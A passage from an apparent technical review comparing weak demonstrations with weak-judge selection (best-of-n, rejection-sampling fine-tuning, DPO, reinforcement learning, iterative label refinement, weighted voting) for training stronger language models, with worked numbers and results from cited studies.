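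Real coverage also grows more slowly than the formula suggests, because some problems are harder than others. Iyengar reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have covered 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem imply 61%, since the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The samples came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), where coverage kept rising with thousands of attempts and eventually reached 98%. The accuracy of taking the most common answer stayed near 43%, because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but is never the most common.

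A model may also be unable to find the good answers among its own samples. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices and had it list 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate the network rated most probable was that close on only 19.2%. The network would have needed an outside judge to find most of the good answers.

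### When right answers are rare

Multiplying the odds does little when the odds are tiny. This is the share of accepted answers that are right for different values of p and t/f:

| Samples that are right (p) | t/f = 2 | t/f = 5 | t/f = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% |
| 60% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

If 1% of samples are right, 98% of the answers accepted by the judge from the running example are wrong. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the judge would need a t/f of 99. If no samples are right, every answer that any judge accepts is wrong.

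An answer accepted after many rejections is more likely to be wrong, because a problem on which the judge has rejected many samples is probably a hard one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that when a model passes a check only once in N attempts, the chance that the passing answer is wrong rises with N. Human experts and language models re-marked accepted answers and confirmed the pattern. Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program that passed the tests and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

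A judge with low average error can still reject every right answer. If only 1% of samples are right, the judge could do this while erring on just 1% of samples. Huang and colleagues proved a more general result. Their coefficient C measures how much more likely the reference policy's good answers would have to become to meet a given target. If the target is to give only right answers, C is 1/p, where p is the fraction of samples that are right. In the worst case, any method that relies on the judge falls short of the target by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the judge's mean squared error. With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, this minimum shortfall is 25 percentage points.

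### Four uses of a verdict

In the simplest use, the strong model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the user sees only that one. The model's parameters don't change, so it loses no abilities, and the developer can replace the judge at any time. But every prompt requires several samples plus the judging, and the shift in the answers is limited. In the running example, if each answer always gets the same verdict, every accepted answer becomes about 1.6 times as likely and every rejected one disappears.

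When there is only one sample and the user gets nothing if the judge rejects it, selection at answer time can lower the user's chance of getting a right answer. In the running example, the chance falls from 60% to 48%. Iyengar found this effect with software agents. Filtering single attempts through a language-model judge lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead.

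The second use is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on what the judge accepted:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Have the judge score them, and discard all but the best or the accepted ones.
3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

The trained model then needs only one sample per prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, compared training on a model's own selected samples with SFT on the solutions supplied with two mathematics datasets. They trained three small Qwen models on each dataset, keeping samples whose final answers were correct. Training on the model's own samples gave a higher average score over seven benchmarks in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The gap was largest for a seven-billion-parameter model, which went from 29.0% to 45.8% with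 its own samples and to 28.4% with the supplied solutions. These results concern whose text the model learns from rather than the effect of a weak judge, because the checker knew the true answers and the supplied solutions were meant to be correct.

With the judge in the running example, a quarter of the training answers are wrong, so a student that fits them perfectly is right 75% of the time. A student could do better if the wrong answers are scattered, just as it can avoid learning a weak model's random errors. Feng and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for a two-label classifier with unlimited data and a judge whose errors are independent. The student becomes perfect if more than half of the accepted labels are right, and always wrong if fewer than half are.

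A developer can repeat the process with new samples from the trained model. If the judge's errors are random each time, the second round raises the odds of a correct answer from 3 to 6, or 86% accuracy, and the third raises accuracy to 92%. If the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict, a student that has fitted the accepted answers writes only answers that pass, so further rounds leave accuracy at 75%. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining in linear regression. In that setting, whether filtering improves the model in the short term depends on the amount of synthetic data and the judge's bias and strictness.

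The third use is preference optimisation, in which the judge compares two of the model's answers and training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The model learns about correctness from pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which make up 48% of pairs when p is 0.6 but only 2% when p is 0.01. If the judge in the running example gives each answer a separate verdict and picks at random when the verdicts match, it prefers the right answer in (1 + t − f)/2, or 70%, of these mixed pairs.

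Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, trains on such pairs without a separate scoring model. Beirami and colleagues describe it as one of several methods that aim to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the judge's score, π the trained model, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of moving away from it. The best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, then β = 1 makes accepted answers 2.7 times as likely relative to rejected ones, and β = 0.1 makes them about 22,000 times as likely. The developer thus controls how far the model moves, and a small β allows much larger shifts than best-of-n with any practical n. But when each answer has a fixed verdict, accuracy in the running example is 68% at β = 1 and approaches 75% as β falls.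 Beyond that point the model has nothing more to learn from an accept-or-reject judge.

The fourth use is reinforcement learning, which can share the same objective but draws new samples from the current model throughout training. GRPO, a common method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then trains the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, and repeats.

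Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled this process with a judge that makes random errors. In this section's notation, the share of right answers changes at the rate

dp/dt′ = η (t − f) p²(1 − p)² / σ

where t′ is training time, η the step size and σ the standard deviation of the verdicts. If t is greater than f, accuracy climbs towards 100%, and a worse judge only makes it climb more slowly. If t is less than f, accuracy falls towards zero. The researchers saw the same reversal when they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. The factor p² is bad news for hard problems, because learning at p = 0.01 is about 600 times slower than at p = 0.6. At p = 0 it never starts, although training on other problems might still help a real model.

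*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also tested artificial errors and found some tolerance for noise. The highest test score during training was 0.892 when the checker made 5% errors of each kind, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%, where its verdicts were random. These are peaks from runs with a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

The prediction of near-perfect accuracy holds only if the judge's errors are random. If the judge accepts a particular mistake every time, that mistake gets the same reward as a right answer. Rad and colleagues found that, among answers with equally good rewards, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. A model could therefore settle on the mistake if it starts out more common than the right answer. Reinforcement learning can move a model further than the other three uses can, including towards the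 judge's mistakes.

### Where the candidates come from

All of these calculations start from p, which depends on how the developer obtains the samples. The developer can prompt the strong model directly, perhaps with a few examples, or first fine-tune it on weak demonstrations and then let the judge choose among its answers. Chat models are usually trained the second way, with demonstrations before comparisons.

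In the running example, 60% of the prompted strong model's samples are right, and selection by the weak judge raises this to 75%. If the strong model has first become an exact copy of the weak one, only 40% of its samples are right, and selection raises this to 57%, which is still below the original model's 60% without a judge. If the strong model imitates the weak one less closely and starts at 55%, selection raises this to 71%. Selection can therefore look ineffective in an experiment because the strong model was first trained to imitate the weak one.

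The judge's error rates may also depend on how strong the sampled model is. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, ranged from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for GPT-4o, apparently because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. The two results are compatible because weaker models write many more wrong programs. For 16 of 19 reward models used as judges, wrong answers from a larger Llama model also passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one, but this difference disappeared after Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that both models' right answers passed equally often.

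So a developer can't assume that t and f measured on one model's answers will hold for another's. Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations might lower f by making the strong model's mistakes cruder, or it might raise f by teaching the strong model the mistakes that a judge built from the same weak model fails to detect. If f rose from 40% to 60% in the running example, selecting from an exact copy of the weak model would give 47% right answers instead of 57%. A more capable judge isn't always better suited to the candidates, either. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by Llama 3 produced a worse student than selection by Llama 2.

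Fine-tuning first may still help when the strong model has had no training as an assistant. Patel (2025) notes in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that a model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. Few of its samples are usable, so even flawed demonstrations could raise p by showing it what an answer looks like. A few examples in the prompt may also raise p without teaching it the weak model's errors.

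## Which route did better when both were tried on the same tasks?

The results depended on how the developer used the judge. When Ye and colleagues had the same small models supply both demonstrations and comparisons, the strong model learned something from the demonstrations, but preference optimisation on the comparisons added little or nothing. The comparisons helped when the researchers used them to choose which demonstrations to replace. Selection has done better in mathematics experiments where the judge learned from correct labels.

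### Weak demonstrations followed by weak comparisons

Ye and colleagues used three models: Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, named with their sizes in billions of parameters. They tested four pairings:

| Task | Weak model | Strong model | How they scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Final number matches the true one |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Final number matches the true one |
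| Database queries in SQL (BIRD) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Query gives the right result when run |
| Instructions, some of them unsafe (SaferPaca) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o compares the answer with a reference |

Each training set was split in half. The weak writer and weak judge were trained on the true answers in the first half, and the writer then produced demonstrations for the prompts in the second half. In all four pairings, a strong model fine-tuned on these demonstrations outperformed the writer. It still fell well short of the same model fine-tuned on true answers, so a judge had plenty of room to improve the result.

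The researchers then ran several rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model wrote six answers to every prompt, the researchers grouped them into three pairs, and the judge picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained the model only on the 15% of verdicts in which the judge was most confident. When Gemma supervised Mistral in mathematics, this filter raised accuracy after one round of DPO from 32% with all the verdicts to 36%.

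Even with the filter, DPO brought little or no improvement over SFT in any of the four pairings, and sometimes made the model worse. When Gemma supervised Mistral in mathematics, accuracy was 35.9% after one round and 34.1% after four.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the weak judge with an oracle that compared both answers with the truth and always picked the better one. DPO then improved the same starting model. So the strong model's samples contained better answers, even after it had imitated the weak model, but the weak judge did not pick them out reliably enough.

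Tuning β, which controls how far DPO moves the model, could not solve the problem. Smaller values worked better with the oracle because they allowed larger changes, but they lowered accuracy with the weak judge because the model learned the judge's errors along with its good verdicts. With the weak judge, only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement, and that improvement was limited.

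A large β is harmful here because it keeps the model close to the reference policy, which in these experiments was the strong model after SFT on weak demonstrations, mistakes included. If the strong model in the running example is right 55% of the time after imitating the weak one, DPO's objective with fixed accept-or-reject verdicts would raise that to 63% at β = 1 but only to 56% at β = 10. A developer who chooses the larger value out of distrust for the judge therefore keeps most of the errors the judge was supposed to remove.

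Ye and colleagues also tried three versions of DPO with loss functions modified to handle noisy preferences. After four rounds in the same mathematics setting, these reached 34.6%, 35.3% and 33.9%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary DPO. Some of the theory behind such methods assumes that preference labels flip at random, but the weak judge's errors were systematic, so there was no reason to expect them to cancel out.

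### Using the judge to repair the demonstrations

The alternative that Ye and colleagues proposed, iterative label refinement (ILR), applies the judge's verdicts to the training data instead of the model. Each round has six steps:

1. Split the current set of demonstrations into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the strong pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy write a new answer to every prompt in the half it was not trained on.
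4. Ask the weak judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it in place of the demonstration. Replace at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole revised dataset.

The split prevents a copy of the model from answering prompts whose weak demonstrations it trained on. Otherwise it would often repeat the mistakes it was meant to fix, because models tend to reproduce what they have memorised. For the same reason, the researchers gave the judge only new answers that differed enough from the old ones. The final number had to differ in mathematics, and the query result in SQL. For general instructions, they kept the half of the answer pairs that were least similar in meaning, according to a numerical measure.

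ILR did better than DPO in all four pairings. The appendix gives exact accuracies for Gemma supervising Mistral in mathematics, along with two versions of DPO that borrow parts of ILR:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on answers written by the two half-data models | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO on pairs of a model answer and a weak demonstration | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
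| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

After four rounds, ILR and ordinary DPO differed by 3.8 percentage points. ILR's accuracy fell in the last round, and a developer without true answers wouldn't know to stop after the third. In mathematics, the improvement was larger when Mistral supervised Llama than when Gemma supervised Mistral, which is encouraging, although two pairings are too few to show a trend.

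In the third row of the table, DPO used the same kind of comparison as ILR, with a strong model's answer on one side and a weak demonstration on the other, but accuracy still fell from round to round. So ILR's advantage can't come only from giving the judge an easier comparison. It probably comes more from restarting from the pretrained model, which was never trained on the demonstrations the judge removed, whereas DPO keeps training a model that has already learned the weak model's mistakes.

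This also lets ILR change the model more. After a single round, the ILR model's KL divergence from the original SFT model was much larger than the DPO model's. A large KL divergence does not necessarily mean the model is overoptimised, since that depends on where the model has moved to.

### When replacing demonstrations helps

Ye and colleagues say the data will become more accurate as long as the judge chooses the better answer more than half the time. Whether that is enough depends on how good the new answers are.

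Suppose 40% of the weak demonstrations are right and 55% of the strong model's new answers are, as in the running example after partial imitation. If the two are independent, 33% of prompts have a wrong demonstration and a right new answer, and 18% have the reverse. The example's judge picks the right answer in 70% of these mixed pairs. With no limit on replacements, it would fix 23% of the demonstrations and spoil 5%, raising the dataset's accuracy from 40% to 58%. Even a judge that was right in only 36% of the mixed pairs would improve the data, because the new answer is the right one in about 65% of them.

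If the numbers were reversed, with 55% of the demonstrations right and 40% of the new answers, the judge would have to be right in more than 65% of mixed pairs to avoid making the data worse. Being right in more than half is always enough only when the new answers are at least as accurate as the demonstrations they might replace. That condition probably held in Ye and colleagues' experiments, since SFT on weak demonstrations usually produced a model better than its training data.

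Ye and colleagues tested whether the judge was necessary by replacing a fixed share of the demonstrations in each round without consulting it. Performance declined in all four pairings. The same arithmetic predicts a gain, since replacing every demonstration with a new answer would take the dataset from 40% to 55%, and replacing a random 15% would still help a little.

They suggest that the cause could be model collapse, the gradual loss of quality when models train on their own unfiltered output. Or the strong model's mistakes may be more regular than the weak model's, which would make the next model more likely to learn them. Whatever the cause, the accuracy of a set of demonstrations doesn't fully determine how good the resulting model will be, and even an unreliable judge helped in a way that simple replacement did not.

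The speed of replacement mattered less. A limit of 5% per round was too slow to improve the data much, while larger limits made the results less stable. With an oracle in place of the weak judge, the refined demonstrations approached or exceeded the accuracy of a strong model trained on true answers, so ILR can make good use of a better judge.

The comparison between ILR and DPO is not perfectly controlled. ILR needs one new answer per prompt in each round and two new fine-tuning runs just to produce the answers, while DPO needs six answers per prompt and continues from the existing model. The methods also differ in where their final training text comes from. An ILR dataset is still mostly weak demonstrations after one round, and the share of strong-model answers grows after that. ILR mixes imitation and selection, so its success is not a clear win for either route.

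### People working against the clock

Small models may not make the same mistakes as people, so Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers supervising Llama 3 70B. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions, spending one to two minutes on each. They had at most one minute for each comparison and were told to spend about 30 seconds. They were not allowed to use search engines or chatbots, and simple screening questions removed careless participants.

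ILR again did better than DPO over two rounds. In about 20% of cases, the workers were at least moderately confident that the model's new answer was better than the human demonstration. They were less inclined to replace answers in the second round. The researchers limited replacements to 10% per round here because that gave the best first-round results of the values they tried. They chose the DPO settings the same way.

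This is evidence that the result isn't peculiar to small language models, but using hurried people as the weak supervisors favours judging. A person who can't write a good explanation of ophthalmology in two minutes may still recognise one in 30 seconds, whereas someone who doesn't understand the subject at all could have trouble with both. The study also tuned its settings using evaluations that a developer with only weak supervision might not have.

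### Keeping the strong model close to itself

If the trouble with DPO was partly that it kept the strong model close to an imitation of the weak one, the obvious remedy is to keep it close to the original strong model. *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop abstract, does this with a method called EVE. The strong model writes the answers, the weak teacher evaluates them, and training penalises the strong model for moving away from its own reference policy. The abstract argues that students overfit to their teachers' mistakes because ordinary learning from weak supervision implicitly pulls them towards the weak model's policy.

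The argument is consistent with the analysis of the SFT loss. In the running example, with β = 1 and fixed verdicts, the objective that DPO maximises gives 68% right answers when the reference policy is the original strong model and 48% when it is the weak model.

According to the abstract, EVE significantly outperforms existing weak-to-strong methods and copes better with unreliable feedback than plain SFT or "refinement approaches". That would be the most direct win for selection over imitation, and it would also challenge ILR if ILR is one of those refinement approaches. But the abstract gives no scores, tasks or model sizes, and doesn't name the methods that EVE beat. The claim fits the theory well, but it deserves less weight than the published numbers from Ye and colleagues.

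### Weighting a judge's verdicts by its confidence

Preference optimisation with a weak judge sometimes works. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali et al., 2026) proposes confidence-weighted preference optimisation. According to EPFL's *CW PO* (2026), the developer fine-tunes a small language model on part of a dataset of human preferences and uses it to label the remaining pairs. The strong model's training then gives more weight to pairs on which the small model is more confident.

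Afzali et al. report that a strong model trained this way, with human labels for only 20% of the data, outperformed one trained by standard DPO with human labels for all of it. The experiment compared weak judgments with human judgments, so it doesn't show whether either would beat weak demonstrations.

It does fit one detail of the mathematics experiment, where discarding the less confident 85% of verdicts made DPO 4 points more accurate. Both results suggest that a weak judge's confidence partly indicates when it is likely to be wrong. The settings are otherwise quite different. In confidence-weighted optimisation, the small model is trained on human verdicts on the same kind of pairs it later labels, whereas Ye and colleagues trained their judges on a weaker model's answers and then had them evaluate a stronger model's.

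### Judges trained on easy problems

A supervisor can also be reliable on only some tasks. People can mark school algebra accurately but may be unable to mark research mathematics. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a judge trained on correctly marked easy problems can be useful on hard ones. Their models are old and their scores are low by today's standards, but the design is unusually good at separating writing answers from judging them.

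The researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. The generators were Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. For the easy problems, the researchers had worked solutions to imitate and labels for training evaluators, but for the hard ones they had only the questions. The test set contained 500 problems from all five levels.

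The solutions came from PRM800K and MetaMath. Those from PRM800K were correct solutions written by a version of GPT-4, with human marks on each step, and those from MetaMath came from ChatGPT. Both models were stronger than Llemma, so the imitation route in this study means copying good answers to easy problems rather than copying a weak model.

Imitation alone was a strong baseline. After SFT on easy MetaMath problems, the 34B model solved 32.2% of the test problems, compared with 35.4% after SFT on problems of all levels. With PRM800K, the scores were 24.8% and 25.6%. On the hard problems alone, the 7B model did slightly better after training on only easy PRM800K solutions, solving 12.2% compared with 9.9% after training on all levels. Demonstrations of hard problems evidently helped these models very little, which limits how much a substitute for them could add.

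### How the evaluators improved the answers

Sun and colleagues trained evaluators to predict whether a whole solution was correct, whether each step was correct, or both. The combined version worked best on PRM800K. On a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, the 7B version judged the outcome correctly 74% of the time. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, it would accept right solutions about 2.9 times as often as wrong ones, which would make it somewhat better than the judge in the running example.

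Weighted voting was the most successful way to use these scores. The generator writes many solutions, the evaluator scores each one, and the developer adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same final answer. The developer then picks the answer with the highest total.

In one problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The correct length is 10 metres. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 metres and 99 gave 10 metres, so an ordinary majority vote would have been wrong. But many of the solutions that gave 36 metres mixed up hours and seconds, and the evaluator gave them low scores. The scores added up to 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres.

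Weighted voting beat majority voting, and by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. The researchers concluded that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do. Their best result was 52.5%, from a 34B generator with 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 256 solutions gave 46.0% with the 34B model trained on easy PRM800K problems, though part of the difference could come from the extra samples.

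A 7B evaluator improved the results of a 34B generator, the tested pairing closest to a weak judge selecting a strong model's answers. A 34B evaluator also helped a 7B generator considerably. So the evaluator didn't have to match the generator in size, at least when it had learned from correct labels.

Picking the solution with the highest score (best-of-n) was competitive with majority voting, which needs no judge, but did clearly worse than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suspect that best-of-n was overoptimising an evaluator that was not good enough for problems this difficult. A single bad solution with an undeservedly high score wins under best-of-n, but under weighted voting it has to outweigh all the solutions that reached a different answer.

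Weighted voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't carry over easily to essays or programs. For programming, the researchers used best-of-n with 500 problems from a benchmark called APPS. They trained Code Llama generators and evaluators of the same size on introductory problems only. These are the shares of problems for which the program passed all the tests:

| Method (34B model) | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
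|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all levels, one answer | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| SFT on introductory problems, one answer | 21.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| The same, best of 16 | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Coverage with 16 samples | 44.0% | 18.3% | 8.0% | 21.4% |

Selection did better than imitation at every level, even when the solutions imitated were to the harder problems. But the evaluator found a working program for only 13.0% of problems, when one was available for 21.4%. At competition level, it found three of a possible eight. The comparison also gives selection more compute, since it allows 16 attempts instead of one.

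### Training against the same evaluators

Voting requires many samples for every question, so Sun and colleagues also used the evaluators as rewards in reinforcement learning. Their main method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that samples from the current model throughout training. This table shows the share of easy and hard test problems that the 7B model then solved with a single answer:

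| Training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then rejection-sampling fine-tuning, true answers to easy problems | 33.2% | 12.6% | 50.4% | 14.5% |
| Or PPO, true answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Or PPO, all problems, with evaluator scores and true answers to easy problems | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
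| Or PPO, true answers to all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |

Training with the evaluator gave the best results in every column. It even beat PPO with the true answers to all the problems, perhaps because an evaluator that scores each step gives the model more to learn from than a check of the final number.

Most of the improvement was on easy problems, however. Compared with SFT, accuracy rose by 17 points on easy problems and 2.7 points on hard ones with PRM800K, and by 10 and 1.1 points with MetaMath. The test set has about 260 hard problems, so the model solved roughly seven more of them with PRM800K and three more with MetaMath. PPO that used only the true answers to easy problems had already gained about five hard problems over SFT with PRM800K and one with MetaMath. Using the hard questions and the evaluator's scores as well added about two more each time.

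These numbers are too small to show that a judge trained on easy problems can teach a model to solve hard ones. The voting results are better evidence, because in voting the evaluator helped mainly on the hard problems. The researchers also chose when to stop reinforcement learning by measuring accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels, which requires true answers to hard problems. A developer without those answers would have to use some other stopping rule and might do worse.

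### Why selection succeeded in some forms and failed in others

The comparisons differ in the quality of the judge, the source of the candidates and the way the verdicts enter training:

| Comparison | Tasks | Supervisor | What did better | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO after weak SFT, against weak SFT alone (Ye and colleagues) | Mathematics, SQL, instructions | Small models | Neither, or SFT alone | The strong model had imitated the weak one first |
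| ILR against DPO (Ye and colleagues) | The same | Small models; people with little time | ILR | ILR also restarts training and uses different text |
| EVE against SFT and refinement | Not stated in the abstract | Weak teacher | EVE | No published figures in the abstract |
| Voting and best-of-n against SFT (Sun and colleagues) | Mathematics, programming | Evaluators trained on easy problems | Selection | Correct training labels and many more samples |
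| PPO against SFT (Sun and colleagues) | Mathematics | Evaluators trained on easy problems | PPO, mainly on easy problems | True answers decided when to stop |

The source of the candidates explains part of the pattern. The Llemma models had learned from correct solutions before the evaluator chose among their samples, whereas the strong models in the DPO experiments had learned to imitate a weak model's mistakes, and the KL penalty kept them close to that behavior. But DPO succeeded from the same starting point when an oracle made the comparisons, so poor candidates alone do not explain why it failed without one.

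A judge's errors also do more damage in some procedures than in others. In ILR, a wrong verdict puts one bad answer into a large dataset, and the next round trains a new model instead of continuing from the last one. If the bad answers have little in common, SFT may not learn them. DPO trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so it reinforces any feature the judge consistently favours, such as a confident tone. The next round then starts from a model that already has more of that feature. Weighted voting limits the damage because it pools the scores of many samples and changes no parameters.

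The judges' training data also differed. Ye and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish true answers from the output of a half-trained weak writer. Under DPO, it had to compare two answers from a stronger model, and both might look much better than anything the weak writer produced. The evaluators in the easy-to-hard experiments also faced unfamiliar material, but only because the problems were harder, and their training labels were correct. A judge trained on noisy labels might not have improved the 34B generator at all.

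Neither group tested the simplest version of the choice, in which a weak model either selects among samples from a strong model that has never seen weak demonstrations or writes the demonstrations for SFT. The results from Ye and colleagues therefore don't rule out that selection would do better there. Selection needs decent samples, though, and these can be hard to get from a pretrained model. With a few easy MetaMath problems in its prompt, the 34B Llemma model solved 19.8% of the test problems, compared with 32.2% after SFT on many such examples. Those demonstrations were good, and a developer with only weak ones would have to weigh the errors they introduce against the ability they draw out.

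## When do weak demonstrations work as well as selection, or better?

A judge can only choose among answers that the strong model writes. If the strong model almost never uses a certain method, such as checking its arithmetic before it answers, the judge will have very few examples of it to select, and even a weak supervisor's demonstrations may be more useful. In recent experiments, student models learned a good deal from small models' reasoning, including reasoning that ended in wrong answers. But the best results came from filtering the demonstrations against known correct answers, which a developer with only a weak supervisor doesn't have.

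### Behaviours that a judge can't select

Best-of-n can make a rare behaviour at most n times as common. Repeated training on selected samples could do more, but the first rounds would include very few examples of the behaviour. Every demonstration can include it.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with three billion parameters, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already sometimes checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

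When Llama was first fine-tuned on worked solutions that contained these habits, it did about as well as Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Solutions that all ended in wrong answers prepared it just as well as correct ones. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, left it at 30–35%, so the improvement didn't come simply from writing longer answers.

The demonstrations came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much stronger than either student, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak model could have written them. The wrong answers may also have done little harm because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct solutions. A weak judge might have accepted more of the mistakes.

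Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested form and content without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 4,600 reasoning traces, which are long solutions that include the model's false starts and checks. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built for reasoning. The researchers damaged the traces in various ways and averaged the student's scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

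| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct traces with all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct solutions with all the preceding reasoning removed | 49.5% |

The paper reports 56.7% for the original model, but that model's four scores average 54.2%. Traces with wrong answers produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct ones did, and most of the difference comes from three of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Shuffling the steps in the traces removed nearly all of the benefit.

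However, QwQ is a strong reasoner, so its wrong traces on hard problems may contain many good steps. A small model's wrong traces could be much worse.

### Reasoning traces from weaker teachers

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students on solutions written by small teachers. The students had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the smallest was a version specialised in mathematics. The teachers had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and had already learned through reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in a training set drawn from levels 3–5 of MATH. The researchers used either all of the solutions or only those with correct final answers.

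These are some of the scores on MATH500. The last column is for students that had reinforcement learning of their own instead of a teacher:

| Student | Student before training | Teacher | Teacher's score | After all traces | After correct traces only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 60.2% | 0.5B | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| 7B | 60.2% | 1.5B | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
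| 14B | 62.2% | 1.5B | 59.0% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| 14B | 62.2% | 7B | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| 32B | 60.4% | 14B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

(The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Another of its tables gives 78.8% instead of 80.0% for the 14B student, and the 82.2% is what its recovery figures imply.)

Unfiltered traces from the smallest teacher lowered the 7B student's score by 8 points. The student still scored 20 points above its teacher, although *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that training a student towards a weaker teacher limits it to the teacher's level. Correct traces from the same teacher raised the student's score by 9 points, and traces from the 1.5B teacher helped even without a filter.

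In the last two rows, the teacher was smaller than the student but solved many more problems than the student did before training, so those results are closer to ordinary teaching by a better model. Only the first three rows test a weaker supervisor, and in two of them the teacher was just slightly less accurate than the student.

Yuan and colleagues summarise their results with a measure called *reasoning gap recovered* (RGR):

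RGR = (student after weak traces − teacher) / (student after reinforcement learning − teacher)

For the 7B student and correct traces from the 1.5B teacher, RGR is (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%, the figure the abstract highlights. Like PGR, RGR counts ability the student already had. The student that fell from 60.2% to 52.0% has an RGR of 41%, but it would have scored 58% on this measure without any training. Measured from its own starting point, it recovered −41% of the gap. RGR is also unstable when the teacher is nearly as good as the student trained with reinforcement learning. For the 32B student, a lead of 1.4 points over reinforcement learning gives an RGR of 187.5%.

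### Why a small reasoner can teach better than a large model

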